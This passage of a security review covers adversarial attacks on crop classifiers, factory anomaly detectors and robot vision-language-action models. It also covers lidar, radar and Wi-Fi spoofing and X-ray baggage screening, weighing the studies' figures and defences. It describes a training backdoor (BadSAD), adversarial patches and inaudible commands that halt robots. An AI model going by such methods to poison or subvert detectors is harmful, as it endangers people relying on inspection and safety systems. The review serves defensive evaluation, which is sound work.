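The new method's advantage over older ones is also small. A single patch from each of three generic methods left ViT-B at 69% or 70%, against 68% for AgroPatch AutoStrike. Differences of this size are hard to interpret, because Wu and colleagues give two figures for ordinary PGD on the same model, 57% in one comparison and 70% in another. In their whole-image tests, a repeated form of FGSM left ViT-B at 74%, while the single-step form left it at 66%. Extra steps should normally help the attacker, so the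 settings may have been too mild. Wu and colleagues argue that the irregular textures of leaf photographs give some natural protection against generic attacks. They may be right, but badly tuned attacks would produce the same result.

The starting accuracy is also somewhat unclear. The paper defines robust accuracy over images that the model had first classified correctly, which would start every model at 100%, but its discussion compares the results with ordinary accuracy, such as the 85% for ViT-B. The choice of baseline changes how far accuracy falls, but not how the models rank under four patches.

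Earlier attacks on plant-disease classifiers mostly altered whole images. Wu and colleagues cite studies led by Luo, You and Zhao, in which white-box attacks showed that small changes could greatly reduce accuracy. The later cassava experiments measured how little of the image an attacker needs to change.

### Two classifiers described as robust

Some developers already present crop classifiers as resistant to attack. They usually use adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly.

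Mwaibale and colleagues used adversarial training on a vision transformer (ViT) for two diseases of common beans in Tanzania, rust and anthracnose. They expanded their dataset to 100,000 images by adding rotated, blurred, recoloured and FGSM-altered copies. The resulting ViT reached an ordinary test accuracy of 99.4%, against 97.4% for a ViT trained without the FGSM images. The researchers also attacked the models with FGSM, at values of ε from 0.01 to 0.05. They report that accuracy fell moderately and stayed above that of the unprotected model, but they give no figures for accuracy under attack, so the size of the drop is unclear. The test also used the same single-step attack as the training, which favours the defence.

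The researchers mainly wanted a model that would work on cheap phones in poor light, rather than one that would resist attacks, and they used FGSM to simulate blur and camera shake. It simulates both poorly because it changes images in the direction that hurts the model most, while blur and shake are not directed against the model. The gain of two percentage points may well be useful to farmers, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle deliberate deception. The researchers also tried training with PGD, using three steps per image, and found slightly better robustness for three times the training time.

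The evidence for cotton is weaker. In *CottonLeafVision*, Ahamed, Easha and colleagues (2026) trained a DenseNet201 network to recognise healthy leaves and six kinds of leaf problem, then applied adversarial training with perturbation sizes (ε) up to 0.2. Validation accuracy was 98.3% with no perturbation and 99.1% at ε = 0.2. They take this as confirmation that the model is resilient, but they don't name the attack or say whether they altered the validation images.

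The models probably weren't tested on attacked images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the image preparation suggests, ε = 0.2 lets each value move by 51 steps out of 255, about 25 times the change that ruined the factory detectors of Cao and colleagues. It would be remarkable for a model's accuracy to rise slightly as the attack grew to this size. A simpler reading is that each row of results describes a separately trained model, and that all of them were tested on ordinary images. In that case the experiment shows that adversarial training didn't spoil normal performance, which is useful, but it doesn't measure resistance to attack.

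A buyer who hears that a crop model is robust should ask for its accuracy on images altered by a multi-step attack whose designer knew about the defence, a figure that neither paper provides.

### Soother parts and mismatched defences

Factory researchers have published clearer before-and-after figures. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes a testbed for attacks on visual inspection, built by STAR, an EU-funded project on AI in manufacturing. Philips supplied images from its household-appliance plant in the Netherlands, as did Iber-Oleff, a Portuguese maker of car air vents, from its own production. The reported results are for the upper part of a Philips baby soother, where a missed defect could hurt a child.

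The classifiers sorted images into good and defective with 93% to 98% accuracy. The researchers then applied four standard attacks. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool each reduced accuracy to below 30%, much worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. NewtonFool reduced it only to 84%.

Rožanec and colleagues tested each of five defences against each attack. Three were simple filters, which reduced the number of colour levels, compressed the image as a JPEG or averaged neighbouring pixels. All three restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool but failed against FGSM and PGD. A more elaborate filter failed even against DeepFool. Only adversarial training remained effective across the attacks.

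This pattern is consistent with how the attacks work. DeepFool searches for a very small change that is just enough to make the model give the wrong answer, so slight smoothing can restore the right one. FGSM changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, which usually pushes the image well past the point where the model's answer changes. A factory that tested its compression filter only against DeepFool would therefore overestimate the protection it provides.

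These experiments also used standard attacks and defences. An attacker who knew that a factory compressed its images could account for the compression when calculating the attack, and the filters' good results against DeepFool might not hold against such an attack. Adversarial training has a different weakness, because it depends on the developer choosing the right kind of attack to train on.

In the STAR scenario, Rožanec and colleagues imagine an adversary who exploits a flaw in the inspection camera and tampers with the captured data. Unlike someone who puts a sticker on a leaf, this adversary edits files, so changes too faint for a printer to reproduce would still work.

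### Anomaly detectors that rank defects backwards

A good production line yields few defective parts, which makes it hard to train an ordinary classifier. Many developers therefore train anomaly detectors on images of good parts alone. Cao and colleagues attacked one such detector, using projected gradient descent (PGD) to lower the anomaly score of each defective part and raise that of each good one.

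Five leading detectors had average AUCs between 0.85 and 0.99 on ordinary images from MVTec AD, a public set covering 15 kinds of object and surface, including screws, pills, cables and leather. After changes of at most 2/255 to each pixel value, the averages fell to between 0 and 0.023. An AUC of 0 means every defective part received a lower anomaly score than every good part, so a factory following the detector would scrap its good parts before its defective ones.

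One remedy is to clean each image before inspecting it. One existing purifier uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It adds random noise to the image to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise. This works well for ordinary classifiers, but in inspection the purifier tends to remove scratches too, because a scratch is also a small departure from how the part should look.

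Cao and colleagues put the purifier in front of CFA, the best of the five detectors on ordinary images, and found no setting that removed the attack while preserving the scratch. With light cleaning, the AUC was 0.932 on ordinary images but only 0.227 on attacked ones. Stronger cleaning raised the AUC on attacked images to at most 0.532, barely better than guessing, and by then the AUC on ordinary images had dropped to 0.787.

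Their own method, AdvRAD, makes use of the side effect. It trains a diffusion model on good parts only. For each image x, it makes a noisy version

xₖ = √ā · x + √(1 − ā) · noise

where ā gets smaller as the noise increases. The model then estimates the clean picture in a single step, and AdvRAD compares this estimate with the original image. A good part comes back nearly unchanged. A scratched part comes back without its scratch, so the difference is large and the anomaly score is high. It doesn't matter that the attacker's changes disappear along with the scratch, since the detector scores what disappeared.

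AdvRAD's average AUC on MVTec AD was 0.939 on ordinary images and 0.811 under PGD attacks. But the attacks reduced the AUC from 0.792 to 0.389 for cables and from 0.944 to 0.390 for pills, leaving both below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The random noise also makes the defence harder to test. A gradient calculated for one random draw may not suit the next, so a simple PGD test can make the defence look stronger than it is. Cao and colleagues therefore averaged gradients over 20 draws. On VisA, a second public set that includes circuit boards and food, this adaptive attack lowered the AUC from 0.813 to 0.739. The AUC stayed above 0.81 for circuit boards but dropped to 0.462 for candles.

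One version of AdvRAD has a mathematical guarantee. It classifies many noisy copies of each image, and if enough of the results agree, no change smaller than a certain size can reverse the overall result. Size here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. For images of bottles, the guaranteed AUC reached 0.92 for changes up to 0.1, but only 0.12 for changes up to 0.2. The PGD tests allow every value to move by 2/255, which gives about 3.5 on the same measure, so the guarantee covers much smaller changes than those in the experiments.

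Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, tried to make adversarial training work for anomaly detectors, but developers have no defective parts to attack during training. Their method, COBRA, makes substitutes by distorting images of good parts, for example by cutting up and rearranging them, and discards any that still look too normal. During training it attacks both the good images and the distorted ones, and learns to push each good image away from its own distorted copy. Earlier methods of this type pushed all images away from one another. This needlessly separated good images from other good images and left a smaller gap between good and bad.

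COBRA's average AUC on MVTec AD was 0.891 on ordinary images and 0.751 under a PGD attack with 1,000 steps from ten random starting points. The strongest of the other attacks, which adapts its search, lowered the AUC to 0.748.

| Detector on MVTec AD | AUC, ordinary images | AUC under PGD | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | 0.992 | 0.002 | Cao and colleagues |
| FastFlow | 0.985 | 0.023 | Cao and colleagues |
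| CFA with the purifier at its best attacked score | 0.787 | 0.532 | Cao and colleagues |
| AdvRAD | 0.939 | 0.811 | Cao and colleagues |
| PatchCore | 0.991 | 0.072 | Mirzaei and colleagues |
| ZARND, an earlier robust method | 0.716 | 0.301 | Mirzaei and colleagues |
| COBRA | 0.891 | 0.751 | Mirzaei and colleagues |

The two teams didn't run identical attacks, so the gap between AdvRAD's and COBRA's results isn't a sound basis for deciding which to buy. The collapse of the undefended detectors is better supported, since both teams found it using different models. For carpet, COBRA's AUC was 0.607 on ordinary images and 0.849 under attack. A working attack shouldn't raise the score, because the attacker could always leave the images unchanged, so either the attack on carpet failed or the figures contain an error.

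Adversarial training reduced COBRA's performance on ordinary images. Across ten other image sets, COBRA averaged 0.841, compared with 0.907 without the training. On VisA, PGD lowered COBRA's AUC only slightly, from 0.752 to 0.738, but PatchCore scored 0.951 on unattacked images. Most factories face ordinary defects every day and may never face an attacker, yet this protection would make them considerably worse at detecting those defects.

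An inspection system whose AUC fell to 0.8 under attack would still rank most defects above most good parts, but it would probably be of little use for sorting them automatically. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), from the car-parts maker Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, uses a more practical measure than AUC. It sets the threshold so that the detector misses 2% of defective parts, then counts how many good parts the detector passes. On VAD, a set of 5,000 images with more than 20 types of real production defect, PatchCore had an AUC of 0.880 without any attack but passed only 16.5% of the good parts. People would have had to recheck the other 83.5%.

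Baitieva and colleagues also consider diffusion models too slow to train and run for most production lines. AdvRAD's single-step estimate is meant to save time, but Baitieva and colleagues included no diffusion models in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether AdvRAD is fast enough.

### A backdoor in the training

An attacker who can influence training does not need to calculate a new change for every image. Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *BadSAD*, planted a backdoor in DeepSAD, an anomaly detector that learns from many unlabelled images and a few labelled ones. DeepSAD trains a network to map each image to a point, with normal images grouped around a centre, and uses the distance from that centre as the anomaly score. The backdoor makes the network move an abnormal image towards the centre whenever the image contains a chosen trigger.

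BadSAD adds the trigger to some normal images and leaves their labels correct, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. It then changes the training objective to draw the triggered images close to the normal ones and to keep abnormal images outside the normal group but near enough for the trigger to pull them in.

The finished detector passed an average of 97.1% of triggered abnormal images as normal on MNIST (handwritten digits), 92.9% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) and 86.7% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The CIFAR-10 figure overstates the attack's effect, because a clean detector already missed 26.6% of the same images. Without the trigger, the AUC on the digits fell only slightly, from 0.976 to 0.962, which a customer could easily overlook. On the colour photographs it fell from 0.774 to 0.675, which a careful acceptance test might catch.

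None of these images shows an industrial part. The researchers chose one class, such as the digit 3, as normal and treated all the others as abnormal. Telling a 3 from a 7 differs from finding a hairline crack, so success rates on one task may not hold for the other.

Cheng and colleagues assume that a malicious outside company controls the whole training process. This is a strong assumption, though a manufacturer that buys a finished model from a contractor is in roughly that position. The assumption matters because adding triggered normal images without changing the training objective was much less effective, succeeding only 4.3% of the time on the digits. But another of their comparisons suggests that a weaker attacker could also do well. An older method called BadNets, which puts the trigger on abnormal images and labels them as normal, succeeded 71% to 85% of the time with the ordinary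 training objective. This method would require control of only some labelled data, although a person checking the images might notice the wrong labels. Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024), in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, also assumed a weaker attacker, with access to only a tenth of the training data, but they tested street scenes, faces and brain scans.

Changing the alarm threshold afterwards didn't solve the problem in the BadSAD tests, because the backdoor still worked at thresholds that kept detection useful. Searching the data or the model for signs of poisoning is a separate defence.

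### From a stored file to a field or a production line

A patch used in a field has to be printed and photographed, and the weather and moving leaves can change how it looks to the camera. Wu and colleagues made a limited test of such changes by distorting their patches before pasting them back into the images. Rotating a patch by 15 degrees raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B from 67.7% to 72.7%, recovering more than a quarter of the accuracy lost to the attack. Changing its size by 20% recovered about a fifth. A patch from LaVAN, an older method, lost nearly half its effect in both cases. Changes in brightness made little difference to any of the patches.

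The researchers tested these distortions one at a time, but a real camera would combine them. They list print quality, viewing distance, leaf movement and shade among the factors they didn't test. Their method also calculates each patch for one particular photograph, whereas an attacker in a field would have to prepare the patch before the photograph was taken. That would require a pattern that works on many different photographs, which is harder to find, and the researchers leave this to future work.

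Backdoor triggers can be fragile too. When Cheng and colleagues showed only part of their trigger, the attack's success rate fell below 20% for nine of the ten clothing classes but stayed above 60% for every class of colour photograph. Dirt or a bad camera angle could defeat some triggers but not others.

The STAR, AdvRAD, COBRA and BadSAD experiments all altered image files, and none of them put an altered part in front of a camera. The X-Adv experiments on baggage screening also included making physical objects. The four studies don't show whether someone could hide a real crack from factory inspection by altering the part itself. A physical attack might be easier at an enclosed inspection station than against a sprayer in a field, because fixed lamps would remove some of the variation that protects the sprayer, but this is a guess that has not been tested.

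The other large assumption is that the attacker has access to the model. Patches that Wu and colleagues made for one ViT had almost no effect on another, so an outsider who guessed the wrong model would have achieved very little. ViT-B scored 85.1% with no attack, 84.0% with patches made for ViT-S, and about 68% with a patch made for ViT-B itself.

Older convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbouring areas of the image, fared worse. Patches made for any of three ViTs reduced one of them, ResNet-34, to about 17% accuracy, the same as a patch made for ResNet-34 itself. Since patches made for different models did equally well, the details of the pattern may not matter much. A plain square of the same size in the same place would help test this. If it did as much harm, the network would be vulnerable to ordinary debris as well as to attackers.

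Mirzaei and colleagues tested COBRA on factory images from MVTec AD using an attack without access to the model's inner workings. The attack lowered COBRA's AUC from 0.891 to 0.834, a smaller drop than white-box PGD caused.

A wrong label does harm only if it leads to a wrong action. A farmer who gets a strange diagnosis from a phone can look at the leaf again. A sprayer that photographs each plant several times as it passes might ignore one misclassified photo, but the cassava experiments did not test this because they used single photographs.

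It also matters whether an attack makes healthy plants look diseased or diseased plants look healthy. In the class-by-class results of Wu and colleagues, only 10% of healthy leaves kept their correct label under attack, compared with 86% of leaves with mosaic disease, by far the most common class. An attack like this would mainly lead farmers to treat healthy plants unnecessarily. It is harder to judge how many diseased plants it would hide, because at least some of the labels in the paper's breakdown of mistakes must be wrong. The breakdown counts 2,320 correct answers for bacterial blight, which has only 218 images in the test set.

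For factory parts, the AUC doesn't show whether an attack caused false alarms or missed defects, because the attackers in these tests altered images of both good and defective parts. An attack could produce an AUC of 0 either by making every good part look defective or by making every defective part look good.

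## Laboratory tests of falsified camera, lidar and radar data

An attacker who can't access an image file may still be able to interfere with the sensor using light, sound or radio energy. Experiments on real sensors show whether an attacker can inject false data this way and how much control the attacker has over that data. Most of this research concerns self-driving cars, so its findings need some adapting to apply to farms, factories and airports. The 2022 review *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* found that almost all lidar spoofing work up to then targeted outdoor autonomous vehicles.

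### Disturbing a camera

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, reproduced six published attacks on cameras and tried them on a robot arm. They describe an attacked image in one of two ways:

I = L + M  or  I = F(L)

L is the ordinary light from the scene, M is light the attacker adds, and F is a change that happens inside the camera after the light arrives.

A strong laser saturates a camera's light-sensitive cells, which then output their maximum value whatever is in front of them. A projected pattern leaves the scene visible but adds shapes to it. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a rapidly flickering light reaches some rows and misses others, which leaves coloured stripes.

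Sound can interfere with cameras that have image stabilisation. These cameras contain a small motion sensor that measures shaking, and software shifts the picture to cancel it. Ultrasound can make the sensor resonate and register shaking that isn't happening. The software then compensates for this false motion and blurs a steady picture, even though the lens and light-sensitive cells are working perfectly.

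Electromagnetic interference can disturb the connection that carries the image to the processor. The receiver discards damaged rows. It works out colours from a fixed pattern across neighbouring rows, so one missing row can spoil the colours of the rows after it. A worse error joins parts of two different frames.

These effects are cruder than a calculated patch, and a person looking at the image would notice most of them. A blinded camera is strictly a loss of availability, but it becomes an integrity problem when the machine keeps using the image as if it were good, as the robots in this study did.

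### A robot arm under interference

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into a robot's movements. Lu and colleagues tested four of them in a simulator and then on a real arm that had to pick up a block and place it. One camera faced the work surface and another was mounted on the gripper. The table shows successes out of ten attempts on the real arm.

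| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected light | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes caused by a laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Stripes caused by electromagnetic interference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Joined frames caused by electromagnetic interference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur caused by ultrasound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

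In total, the models succeeded in 12 of 240 attempts under camera interference, compared with 33 of 40 without it. Across the experiments, the arm dropped objects, hit its surroundings, picked up the wrong thing or moved erratically. The success counts don't show whether an attacker could choose among these outcomes.

The real and simulated results differ substantially for the better models, although Lu and colleagues describe them as strongly aligned. Under the strongest simulated light projection, pi0-fast still completed between 59% and 98% of its tasks, depending on the task set, but it failed all ten attempts on the real arm. With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 25% could fail every time by chance, but one with a rate of 90% almost certainly wouldn't. The simulated interference may have been milder than the real thing, or the models may have been more fragile on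 the real arm, where they had trained on only one hour of demonstrations. Either way, the simulation overstated robustness, and a manufacturer shouldn't accept a simulated robustness score without a physical test.

The tests on the real arm also don't compare the attacks with ordinary faults, such as a smeared lens or a failing lamp. If the arm fails just as often under those faults, it handles unfamiliar images poorly in general, and a factory would discover this in normal use long before an attack.

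The study also tested inaudible commands sent to the robot's microphone. Adding an instruction not to move stopped OpenVLA-OFT in all ten attempts, while pi0 and pi0-fast completed nine of ten. But when noise drowned out the genuine instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded seven times and pi0 never did. Lu and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA-OFT is easier to mislead with words because its design makes it better at following them.

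The defence was adversarial training, with simulated camera interference in 30% of the data. In the simulator, it raised OpenVLA's success on object-handling tasks under medium blur from 0% to 66.6%, but under joined frames only from 0.6% to 3.4%. Success on undisturbed images fell by about three percentage points on average, which is a small loss for the improvement. However, as with the bean classifier, the test used the same kinds of attack as the training.

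### False points and missing points in lidar

A basic lidar receiver can't distinguish its own returning pulse from one sent by another source. A false pulse that arrives one nanosecond before the real echo makes the surface appear 15 centimetres closer.

The first spoofing experiments, in 2015, sent the lidar's own pulses back to it. The false objects could not appear closer than the attacker because the returned pulses arrived too late. From 2017, researchers overcame this limit by predicting when the lidar would fire next, which was possible because early models scanned in a fixed pattern. The first of these attacks created about ten false points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported at most 200, on a single model, the Velodyne VLP-16.

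Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, raised the number of false points above 6,000, enough to draw a recognisable car or person. They also tested nine lidar models, where earlier studies had used one. Three were older designs, and six were newer ones with features meant to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other. Some of the newer models slightly randomise the timing of their pulses. Another, the Hesai XT32, appears to use pulse fingerprinting, which means it sends pulses in pairs and accepts only echoes with the right spacing.

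The main results cover seven of the nine lidars. To remove real points, the researchers flooded each lidar with pulses, which made it record random distances instead of the true ones. This method doesn't require predicting when the lidar will fire.

| Lidar | Feature | False points added | Real points removed | Share removed in the attacked sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 | 78% |
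| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 9,711 | 8,778 | 72% |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 | 25% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 | 80% |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 | 91% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 | 44% |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 | 2% |

The counts for the Ouster were low mostly because the researchers had no suitable laser to match its unusual wavelength. Its random timing may have contributed little.

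The number of false points matters less than their arrangement. The attackers could place points in a chosen shape only on the VLP-16; the 19,182 false points on the Livox were scattered noise. Even on the VLP-16, individual points were typically off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape jumped by about 35 centimetres from one frame to the next.

### What random timing changed

If the attacker misjudges the moment of firing by Δt, the false point lands cΔt/2 away from its intended position, where c is the speed of light. Sato and colleagues measured the timing of five lidars and found that this position error had a standard deviation of 1.5 metres on the lidar with the least random timing. On the one with the most random timing it was 110 metres, which would scatter the points of a false car too widely to resemble a car.

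Whether the vehicle reacts depends on the model that processes the lidar points. Sato and colleagues calculated this by applying the measured errors to recorded street scans. With no timing error, five detectors trained on the same public dataset reported a false car in 80% to 100% of cases. Random timing lowered the averages to between 16% and 34%. But when the researchers trained one detector design on five different datasets, the attack's average success rate under random timing ranged from 10% to 100%. The two most vulnerable versions would report a car from as few as ten points. Buyers therefore need information about the detection model as well as the lidar to judge the risk.

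A detector that can recognize a car from ten lidar points is easy to fool with false cars, but it is hard to make it miss real ones. This explains why pulse fingerprinting, with about 100 spoofed points still getting through, lowered the calculated success of inserting false cars by only 3% on average. It lowered the success of removing real cars by 63%, because losing 100 points hardly changes a car's outline.

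Random timing is a much weaker defence against attacks that remove objects, because a flood of pulses hits the lidar whenever it fires. In an outdoor test, flooding hid five stationary cars for more than ten seconds from a detector used in Baidu's driving software.

Recent papers reach different conclusions about these features, but they can both be right because they study different attacks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which studies an attack that adds moving false shapes, calls random timing an effective defence. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), which studies flooding that removes real points, concludes that no existing feature is enough to prevent missed pedestrians. The second paper also reports that false points look statistically the same as real ones once the lidar has turned its raw signal into a point cloud, so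 a defender who stores only the cloud loses useful evidence.

Pulse fingerprinting worked well until attackers adapted to it. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used partial knowledge of the lidar's scan to get past the spacing check. On three commercial lidars, their method removed over 96% of the points within a sector 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. Outside the laboratory, they tracked a car driven at up to 60 km/h from 110 metres away, and their basic flooding attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. Earlier teams had worked at no more than 15 metres, on vehicles that were stationary, moving at walking pace or driving alongside the attacker.

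The crash and the high-speed result come from different experiments. The crash occurred in a test where driving software controlled the vehicle and failed to detect a car-sized object ahead. Sato and colleagues ran the removal part of that test at 5 km/h, at night, on a closed private road. The lidar was a VLP-32c, an older design.

The obvious answer is a more complicated fingerprint. The difficulty is that more pulses per measurement put more laser energy into the eyes of anyone nearby, or else leave less for each pulse and shorten the range. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, keep two pulses but vary both their spacing and their relative strength at random. The receiver accepts a pair only if

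|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ  and  |r̂ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt and r are the spacing and strength ratio it sent, the marked versions are what it received, and τ and ε are tolerances. Distance weakens both pulses equally, so a genuine echo keeps its ratio.

In a test by Nonaka and colleagues, flooding erased a pedestrian 40 metres away, and none of the measurements succeeded. With the double check, 73% succeeded. The researchers applied the check afterwards to data from two indoor scans at different laser strengths, so the chip has not yet run it live. They also tested only the basic flood, not the version that defeated the earlier fingerprints.

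Checks on light pulses do not cover every way to attack a lidar. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that electromagnetic interference can affect the sensor's receiving circuit, its internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer its beam, even in products that have passed strict compatibility testing.

### Changing the data after capture

A lidar sends its measurements to the vehicle's computer in timestamped packets. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who has compromised the sensor itself, for example through a supplier or a software update. This attacker sees only that sensor's packets and has no access to the driving software or the other sensors. The attacker must also produce the false data in real time, so slow calculations can't be used.

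Hallyburton and colleagues describe four checks that the receiving computer can make. The number of points must not exceed what the lasers could have produced or fall below a plausible minimum. If the lidar reports two echoes per pulse, the second must be farther away. Packets must also arrive at regular intervals, which the computer checks by applying the residual test from the theory section to the time between packets.

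All four check the form of the data. Most of them don't detect an attacker who changes the distances inside the packets but leaves the number and timing of the packets the same. Attacks that met these constraints caused emergency braking and collisions in simulators and on recorded drives. Comparing lidar with camera detections reduced the success rate of false objects to below 20%.

Altered camera data did little harm in the same study because the vehicle located objects mainly by lidar. This result does not apply to an inspection station or to a sprayer that finds weeds by camera alone, since neither has lidar to compensate for the altered images.

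Factory cameras may send their frames over a network that doesn't authenticate them. Checks on frame size, order and rate would not detect a false picture of the right size that arrived in sequence and on time. Signing each frame with a secret key would expose frames swapped by an intruder on the network, but not false frames signed by a compromised camera.

### Radar and imitated scenes

For radars that sweep their frequency, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, give the relation that turns the echo into a distance:

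f = 2dS/c

where f is the difference in frequency between the outgoing wave and the echo, d the distance, c the speed of light and S the rate at which the frequency rises. Distance is proportional to f, so a false signal that makes f 10% too high puts the object 10% too far away. The radar gets speed separately, from small changes between successive sweeps. A convincing false object therefore has to approach at the speed it appears to have, which gives the defender something to check.

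MadRadar and mmSpoof are two research projects on deceiving car radars. As with lidar, attackers can create false objects, hide real ones or make objects appear in the wrong place. They can do this with specially made reflectors or by sending back altered copies of the radar's signal, according to *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026).

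Their own study, from November 2026, goes a step further and imitates a whole event. A metasurface is a panel of many small reflectors that a computer can switch individually, which changes how the panel reflects radio waves. Kortz and colleagues used one against sensing systems that detect movement and breathing from Wi-Fi signals. What the receiver measures is the sum of the fixed surroundings, any real event and the panel:

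H = H_static + H_event + H_panel

In an empty room, H_event is zero. The attacker records a real event beforehand, trains a neural network to predict the effect of each panel setting, and searches for a sequence of settings that makes H_panel match the H_event of the recorded event. This is a physical version of the undetectable attack in the linear theory, because the false data are consistent with another possible state of the world. An earlier metasurface attack, RISiren, copied only the frequency shifts that a moving person causes, and left an unnatural square pattern in the raw signal that a defender could have spotted.

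In the simplest laboratory test, with one link at one frequency, the error was about 0.02% of the signal's energy. Two measurements of the same unchanged scene differed by about 0.008%. In a test on ordinary Wi-Fi equipment, the attacker replayed a recording of someone breathing at 10.0 breaths a minute where nobody was breathing. Three published methods for measuring breathing gave readings of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute.

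The attacks succeeded less often when the attacker had no direct access to the signal. One classifier recognised 92% of genuine activities, such as walking or clapping. It gave the attacker's intended label to 58% of the imitations when the attacker had an extra antenna in the room, and to 34% when the attacker had practised in a copy of the room. Guessing would give 20%. Much of the loss with the copied room arose before the panel was involved, since the classifier recognised only 46.7% of the genuine recordings made there.

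The attack needs a nearby panel, a scene that stays still and a known frequency band. It also gets harder when the sensor uses more links and frequencies. Imitating one link at one frequency worked well, but the imitation of clapping no longer passed as a genuine measurement when it had to cover 16 links and the full band. Many radars use wide bands and several antennas, so they may be harder to deceive than Wi-Fi, but Kortz and colleagues didn't test a radar. They advise defenders to use more links and frequencies, check them against one another and keep the sensor's settings secret.

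### A tractor, a factory robot and an airport radar

A tractor resembles the road vehicles in the lidar tests in that it works in the open, often within sight of a public road. A sprayer at 15 miles an hour moves at less than half the speed of the test car, and its path up and down the rows is easy to predict. Distance helps the farmer, because much of a large field lies more than 110 metres from the nearest road. Rough ground also helps. The moving-vehicle tests relied on a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, and a machine that pitches over ruts would be harder to keep in the beam. The likely harm is an undetected person or obstacle, or repeated needless stops.

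A person at the edge of the field has no clear view into the cameras that look down at the crop from a sprayer boom, and the machine has many of them. The robot-arm experiments involved two cameras on a bench and provide no evidence that an outsider could disturb all the cameras on a boom at once.

Some machines also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on this kind of positioning in a moving robot. It is the most relevant lidar evidence for mobile factory robots, and for tractors that navigate this way among trees where satellite signals are poor. The method also scores how vulnerable the matching is to false points, which an operator could use to find the weak stretches of a route. The countermeasure in *D-SLAMSpoof* suppressed the sudden jumps in position that false points caused,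 but it was hard to tune for an unknown route. This matters less for a factory robot, which drives the same route every day.

For a fixed robot arm, speed and range hardly matter. The arm's base and its cameras don't move, the lighting is constant and the task repeats, so an attacker who got inside could prepare carefully and wouldn't need to track anything. The main protection is the factory wall, which does little against an employee or a contractor. The results for vision-language-action models apply directly only to arms that run them. A robot that follows a programmed path and uses a camera just to find the part can fail in fewer ways, but a false position could still send it to the wrong place. Xiao and colleagues link incorrect sensor readings to deaths caused by industrial robots, and they find that neither feedback control nor combining sensors fully prevents attacks on sensor hardware.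 A safety stop that doesn't depend on the cameras would limit injuries, though the arm could still spoil the product.

An airport surveillance radar has the least in common with the tested equipment. It typically sends powerful pulses through a rotating antenna to detect aircraft tens of kilometres away. The Wi-Fi panel worked because it was close to the devices, and its reflection weakens with distance from both the transmitter and the receiver. The car-radar methods assume short range and a different type of signal. The general weakness remains, since a pulse radar also has to accept echoes that resemble real ones, and armed forces have long exploited this with decoys and replayed signals. An airport radar is also easier to attack than a car in some ways, because it stays in one place, its location is publicly known, and it is visible from well outside the fence. However, controllers normally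 also receive replies from aircraft transponders, and a false echo alone wouldn't produce one.

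## Experiments on airport baggage X-rays and body scans

A traveller can't reach the X-ray source or detector inside a baggage scanner, but can choose what goes in the bag. A body scanner is more exposed to outside signals because it picks up radio waves from the space around it. In the two most relevant airport studies, researchers changed the contents of a bag in one and the signal reaching a body scanner in the other.

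### Why X-rays leave shape rather than colour

The adversarial patches in the crop experiments worked through colour and fine texture. A baggage scanner records almost nothing of a printed pattern, because X-rays pass through ink. Software colours the image on the operator's screen according to how strongly each part of the bag absorbed the beam, so the objects' own colours do not appear. Under the attenuation law, an object affects the measurement only through its material and the amount of it in the beam. Variation in that amount across the object appears in the image as a shape. To produce a calculated pattern in an X-ray image, an attacker therefore has to design a solid object.

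In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe their work as the first study of adversarial attacks on X-ray detection of prohibited items. They wrote the scanner's conversion from thickness to screen colour as a differentiable formula, which let them trace the detector's error back through the image to an object placed in the bag. They could then adjust that object in small steps, much as PGD adjusts pixels. A second program searched for the positions where the objects most reduced the detector's accuracy. Unlike ordinary concealment, the attack left the prohibited item visible in the image, so an officer could still have seen it.

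### Results on stored images

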